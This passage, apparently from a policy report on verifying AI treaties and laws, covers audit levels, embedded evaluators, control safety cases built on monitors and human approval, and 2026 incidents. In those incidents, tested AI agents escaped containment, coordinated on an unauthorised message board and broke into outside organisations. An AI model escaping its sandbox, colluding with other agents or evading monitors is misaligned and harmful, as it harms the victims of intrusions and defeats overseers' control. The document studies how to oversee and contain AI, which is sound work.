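| AAL-2 | Spend months testing systems, with some internal access, and check records and interview staff | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
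| AAL-3 | Monitor the whole company for years with full access | Very sophisticated deception or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The levels mainly describe how hard it would be to deceive the auditor. An AAL-2 audit could show that a careless company had ignored its own rules, which is often what verifying a risk-management duty requires. Only an AAL-4 audit would justify confidence if the company were determined to cheat. Even an AAL-4 audit would not make rare failures easier to predict, because auditors could have every document and still not know how a model will behave in a situation nobody thought to test.

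Some evaluators have begun to get deeper access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators work inside companies and try to verify or falsify the companies' safety claims. This makes a vague duty easier to audit. For example, if a company says "we monitor all internal use of our models", an evaluator can disprove the claim by finding one unmonitored use.

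Another Apollo Research post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing the finished model comes too late. Its example is OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The problem arose well before any release, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. A treaty that required an audit only before public release would have the same weakness.

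In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six team members received company computers and office space, but not customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories, but it cannot veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

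This is much better than the terms of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these give less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could offer less next year.

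### What a safety case can add

A safety case could also reduce the number of trials needed, because it combines test results with reasons for expecting a system to be safe. For example, an AI system might be able to escape only by getting past three independent barriers, such as a limit on its network access, a monitor that reads its actions and a human who approves sensitive steps. If each barrier fails at most 1 per cent of the time, all three fail together at most once in a million attempts. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 400 trials of each barrier without a failure, or 1,200 in all, compared with three million if the whole system were tested directly.

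The saving depends entirely on the barriers being independent. A capable system that discovered how the monitor worked might also learn how to mislead the human. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that something defeated all three barriers at once, the true risk would be about a hundred times the calculated risk. Auditors would have to look for such common causes of failure, and could easily miss one.

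Defenders of safety cases point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept structured arguments about rare failures. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand aircraft and medical device failures much better than AI failures, and that physics and chemistry limit what those products can do. Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for narrower claims, such as a limit on errors in a defined task.

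A control safety case avoids part of Seth and Sankarapu's objection. The developer assumes that the model may have hidden goals and argues that safeguards would prevent serious harm anyway, so nobody has to prove that the model has no such goals. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this limits the risk only while the safeguards work, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself. But treaty drafters can choose what evidence to require. A duty to show that safeguards would contain a hostile model seems easier to audit than a duty to show that the model is not hostile, provided that the developer keeps the model inside those safeguards. The safety case would no longer apply if somebody stole the model's parameters and ran it without the safeguards.

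### When the auditor works for a rival state

Most current audits involve some trust between the company and the auditor. The company usually invites the audit, and Brundage and colleagues expect it to have a chance to fix problems before the results appear. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the host government might help a company deceive inspectors, and its intelligence services could forge records or hide whole facilities. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that verifying cooperation between the two countries on basic safety standards might require AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade".

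The host would also have more to fear from the auditor, since a rival could exploit any weaknesses the audit found. Anthropic does not give METR the details of its model architecture, even though they have worked together for over a year. A government seems unlikely to give a rival's inspectors more information than that.

Secure enclaves might let the inspectors test a model without taking it away. They could also hide the tests from the host, so that it could not train the model to pass them or learn what the inspectors knew about subjects such as biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of one such system by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Each government would also have to trust the enclave's hardware, even though one of them might well have made it.

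A commercial auditor may be too lenient because the company pays its fees, while an inspector from a rival state may be too harsh because an adverse finding could delay a competitor. Bias can do little to distort a check that a required test was done before release, but it can easily distort a judgement of whether the test was good enough. A panel with members from several countries could make that judgement, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 audits may need this kind of representation.

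Governments would then need rules for a split panel and for missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason, with a fair procedure for disputes. A state, however, could cite national security to withhold almost anything from a rival. A treaty could require the host to offer another way of proving the same point, such as letting the panel's neutral members read the file, and forbid use of the model until it does.

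## AI rules and pledges already in operation

In August 2026 the European Union gained legal powers to demand the kind of evidence that treaty inspectors would need. That autumn it used them to question two companies whose AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. Outsiders can check much less under most other commitments on advanced AI, including the only treaty on the subject, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention.

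### A treaty that leaves the choices to its parties

The Framework Convention is mainly a risk-management treaty. Article 16 (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures" to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring and documentation, and testing before first use "where appropriate". An outside reviewer could check whether a government has such measures, but would struggle to show that they were too weak, because the article sets no level of acceptable risk.

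The word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already had, so a government that changed nothing could comply fully. The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, that the measures may also consist of guidance with no legal force.

The convention comes closest to a prohibition in Article 16(4), under which each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is specific but requires only an assessment. The explanatory report leaves each party to decide which uses are incompatible and whether they call for a ban or something milder. If a government spent a week reviewing software that scores citizens' loyalty and concluded that it was acceptable, other parties could not easily say that the government had broken Article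 16(4), even if they strongly objected. The paragraph also does not require governments to publish the assessment, so a failure to make one might go unnoticed.

Parties have even more freedom over how they treat private companies. They must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but for other companies they need only "address risks and impacts" and declare how they will do so. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary. Two parties could therefore have quite different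 duties for identical laboratories, and either could amend its declaration at any time.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore probably apply to a test in which an AI agent broke into a real company's systems and read its customers' data.

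The explanatory report uses the phrase "obligation of result" for the duty to bring domestic law into line with a state's existing human rights obligations. The convention is not meant to create new human rights. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an academic article, argues that the convention's principles can still guide the development of human rights standards. If courts accept that, the convention might affect AI companies mainly through human rights cases instead of its own procedures.

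The convention's oversight procedures are light. Each party must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must empower an independent national body to oversee compliance. A conference of the parties chooses the format of the reports and can make recommendations. The convention provides for no international inspectors, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has a similar system, but holds review meetings on a fixed three-year cycle.

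The convention had not taken effect by late October 2026, so it has no compliance record yet. Twenty states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If four more countries, including at least three member states, all ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and their first reports might not arrive until 2029. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the convention enters into force, with the consent of every party.

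### Bans and risk duties in one European law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and puts risk-management duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the bans take more judgement to enforce than others. The Act forbids building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and a regulator can prove a breach by showing how a company collected its images. The Act also forbids manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so the regulator has to prove the harm or its likelihood as well as the manipulation.

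Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes amendments that, from 2 December 2026, ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The amendments also postpone the existing rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Legislators could write the ban quickly because most people know what it targets. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards that were not ready.

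Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address. A developer that never evaluated its model would breach a specific duty, and one with weak safeguards would breach a duty of care. A model's escape from control may be good evidence that the developer breached one of these duties, but it is not itself a breach.

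The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains the two powers that matter most for verification. Under Article 91, the office can require a developer to supply documents and other information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

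The office can choose whether to use these rights, but each comes with a duty on the company to cooperate. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The office can therefore fine a company for refusing without proving that its model was dangerous, a power that an inspection right such as (d) needs. Before August, the office could only request access. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

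The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, although Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had reported them three days earlier. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Compliance with this rule is easy to verify by checking whether the summary is on a company's website. Another set asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release, and someone has to judge whether the answers are good enough. The office had few people for this work. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on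 AI safety.

### The first case under the Act

The AI Act's first real test concerns two sets of break-ins that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained access to three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had briefed the Commission before its powers took effect.

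*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

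In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the break-in itself was undisputed, but no regulator had decided whether it violated the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to show what the companies should have foreseen and done, whereas an outcome-only duty such as (b) would mainly have required it to show that the agents had escaped human control.

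The Commission may also have to show that the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the tests. The Commission's better answer is that Article 55 requires developers to address risks from the development of their models as well as from their use. Bloomberg's sources make this argument when they say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the companies would reply that they meant to test in simulated ones. The Commission's case would be easier for any model that was already on the market when the company tested it.

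This argument would be weaker under the Council of Europe's wording, because its research exemption does not cover tests that could themselves harm people's rights. A treaty on frontier AI that copied the EU's exemption would have a gap at the stage when these incidents happened.

The EU case also overstates what a treaty body could do. The Commission deals with companies that want to sell in its market, and courts have authority over both sides. An inspectorate dealing with the United States or China would have neither advantage. Even the Commission has to consider retaliation. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under another law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

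### What American states chose to require

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, instead requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents to the state.

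Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to argue about how much risk was unreasonable. Enforcing SB 53 requires checking whether a company has published a framework and whether it did what the framework says. Both checks are much easier, but a company can make compliance easy by writing an undemanding framework.

Illinois's audit law adds the kind of outside check that California dropped. The state can easily confirm that an audit took place, but the audit's value depends on what the auditor may see and what the law requires the auditor to assess.

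### Pledges that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. In treaty terms, this was a specific duty with a risk-based trigger. A pause is easy to observe, but Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate. It removed the promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

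Nobody could accuse Anthropic of a breach, since it changed the rule before acting against it and needed no one else's consent. The change also illustrates the problem in the strategic models, where a developer that stops alone may let a rival take the lead. A treaty could address both weaknesses by binding rivals too and requiring their agreement to any amendment. Someone other than the developer would still need to decide when safeguards were adequate.

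Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord alongside President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is easy to check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee. Internal controls are a risk-management commitment, but each company can largely set its own standard for them. The accord is voluntary, so if a signatory dismissed its auditor, the others could complain but could not take it to court. A breach might still hurt the company if investors or customers cared about it. The accord's commitments apply only to companies, so the United States owes nothing under it to any other state.

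### What governments have promised one another

The diplomatic commitments of 2026 are mostly looser than the domestic laws. Twenty countries and the European Union called for control of frontier models, but their call created no obligations. A government that joined it and then failed to control its own laboratories would look insincere but would not be in breach.

In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they described the dialogue differently. According to the American account, reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026), both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026), called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could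 matter because a dialogue on superintelligence might lead to limits on training, while one on AI in general could spend years on trade and standards.

An incident channel is a discretionary right unless the governments also agree on when they must use it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing within an hour or say nothing. Silence would breach the arrangement only if it required notification, defined "incident" and set a deadline. The channel could still be very useful in a crisis, since a government that can explain an accident quickly is less likely to have it mistaken for an attack.

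According to the American account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The duty is specific as worded, but without a written text the two governments could disagree about whether an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds has "taken part", whether routine supply orders count as military decisions, or whether they ever made the commitment. They would have another chance to put some of the agreement in writing at the G20 summit expected in Miami in December.

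| Commitment | Form | What would show a breach | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe: measures against AI risks | Risk-management duty | No measures, or none of a required kind | The parties, by negotiation |
| Council of Europe: assess the need for a ban | Specific duty to make an assessment | No assessment | Each party judges which uses are incompatible |
| EU: ban on systems that generate sexual content without consent | Specific duty | The content, and the lack of consent | National regulators, then courts |
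| EU: systemic-risk rules | Risk-management duty with some specific duties | A missing evaluation or report, or weak safeguards | The Commission, then courts |
| California's SB 53 | Specific duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | No framework, a departure from it or an unreported incident | Courts, if the attorney general sues |
| Anthropic's former pause pledge | Specific promise with a risk-based trigger | Development without adequate safeguards | Anthropic |
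| White House accord | Voluntary mix of specific and risk-management commitments | No external auditor, for example | No court |
| US-China incident channel | Discretionary right | Nothing, without a duty to notify | Each government |
| Human part in military decisions | Specific duty in wording, but with no agreed text | A decision that no human took part in | Each government |

### Who noticed when the agents got out

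Detection worked badly in the summer's incidents. During an OpenAI test, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. METR investigated afterwards and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A monitor that checked for any contact between the agents could have detected these exchanges without interpreting the agents' plans.

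Anthropic's case took longer to become public. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without permission, in tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed American government sites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If she is right, the companies may have obeyed the reporting rule without fully informing the regulator.

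These incidents have no comparison group. Nobody knows how many similar escapes went unnoticed, or whether companies under stricter rules would have found theirs faster. Incidents that hurt an outsider are more likely to become public than ones that stay inside a company's network, so victims may be the first to notice less often than in the known cases.

### What a reporting duty would need

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. If Anthropic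 found the earliest break-in shortly before disclosing it, even a one-day limit would have shortened the three-month delay very little.

Requiring companies to look for escapes would therefore do more than shortening the reporting deadline. A treaty could require developers to record everything their agents send out of a test and to review the records every seven days. With a five-day reporting limit, a regulator would hear of an escape within 12 days, provided that the review caught it. Inspectors could check dated logs to verify that the reviews took place, without waiting for an incident. Mandatory reviews would also remove the incentive not to check, which companies have when the reporting deadline runs only from discovery.

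The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's systems and injures nobody could fall outside both definitions. A treaty concerned with loss of control should probably include near misses, because a warning that comes only after someone has died may be too late.

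A broad definition also has a drawback. If 20 developers each reported 50 near misses a month, an office with 40 safety staff would receive 25 reports per person and might overlook the important one. The office could ask for immediate reports only when an agent reaches a computer that its operator did not authorise, and for a monthly count of everything else. The count would give the office something like the overall picture that Virkkunen lacked.

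Victims should also be able to report, since Hugging Face disclosed the incident before OpenAI had identified the source. Under a treaty, the victim may be in another country, so the company has to warn its own government, which then warns the victim's government. If each step took the full five days, the victim's government would hear ten days after the company did. Notifying an international body directly would be faster, though governments might not want their companies to admit to a hack abroad before officials had seen the report.

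### What a containment duty would need

Negotiators could write a duty to contain agents in any of the binding forms, and the two main cases would have different outcomes under each. One option is a specific duty not to run dangerous tests on any machine with a route to the public internet. Anthropic's tests would have breached this duty. According to KultureGeek, a configuration mistake at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. An inspector could have found that connection before the test began by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. The duty would have to cover contractors, because otherwise a developer could comply by outsourcing its riskiest tests.

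OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment by exploiting a flaw in internal software. Nobody knew about the flaw, so a routine inspection would probably have passed the environment. A stricter rule requiring complete physical separation, with no cable or wireless link to any outside network, might have stopped them. It would also make many legitimate tests slower and more expensive, and would rule out some entirely, since developers sometimes need to see how an agent behaves on the live internet.

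A risk-management duty to use "adequate" containment could be adjusted to each test, but it would lead to the dispute the Commission now faces. OpenAI could say that no reasonable company would have found the flaw in advance. The Commission could answer that a company testing hundreds of agents for hacking ability should expect them to find flaws, and should have been watching the traffic between them. The Commission's argument seems stronger since July 2026, because a regulator can now point to a known example. Under a due diligence standard, the next developer to lose control of its agents in this way will find it harder to say it was surprised.

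An outcome-only duty, under which any unauthorised access to an outside computer is a breach, would have covered both cases however the agents escaped. A breach would also have been fairly easy to prove, since the victims' records show the intrusion. As under (b), proof would come too late to prevent the harm. That is tolerable when the damage is a stolen password, but much less so if an agent copies itself somewhere its developer cannot reach. The duty might also give a careful company a reason to hide an escape that no outsider had noticed. Drafters could reduce that incentive by penalising concealment much more heavily than the escape.
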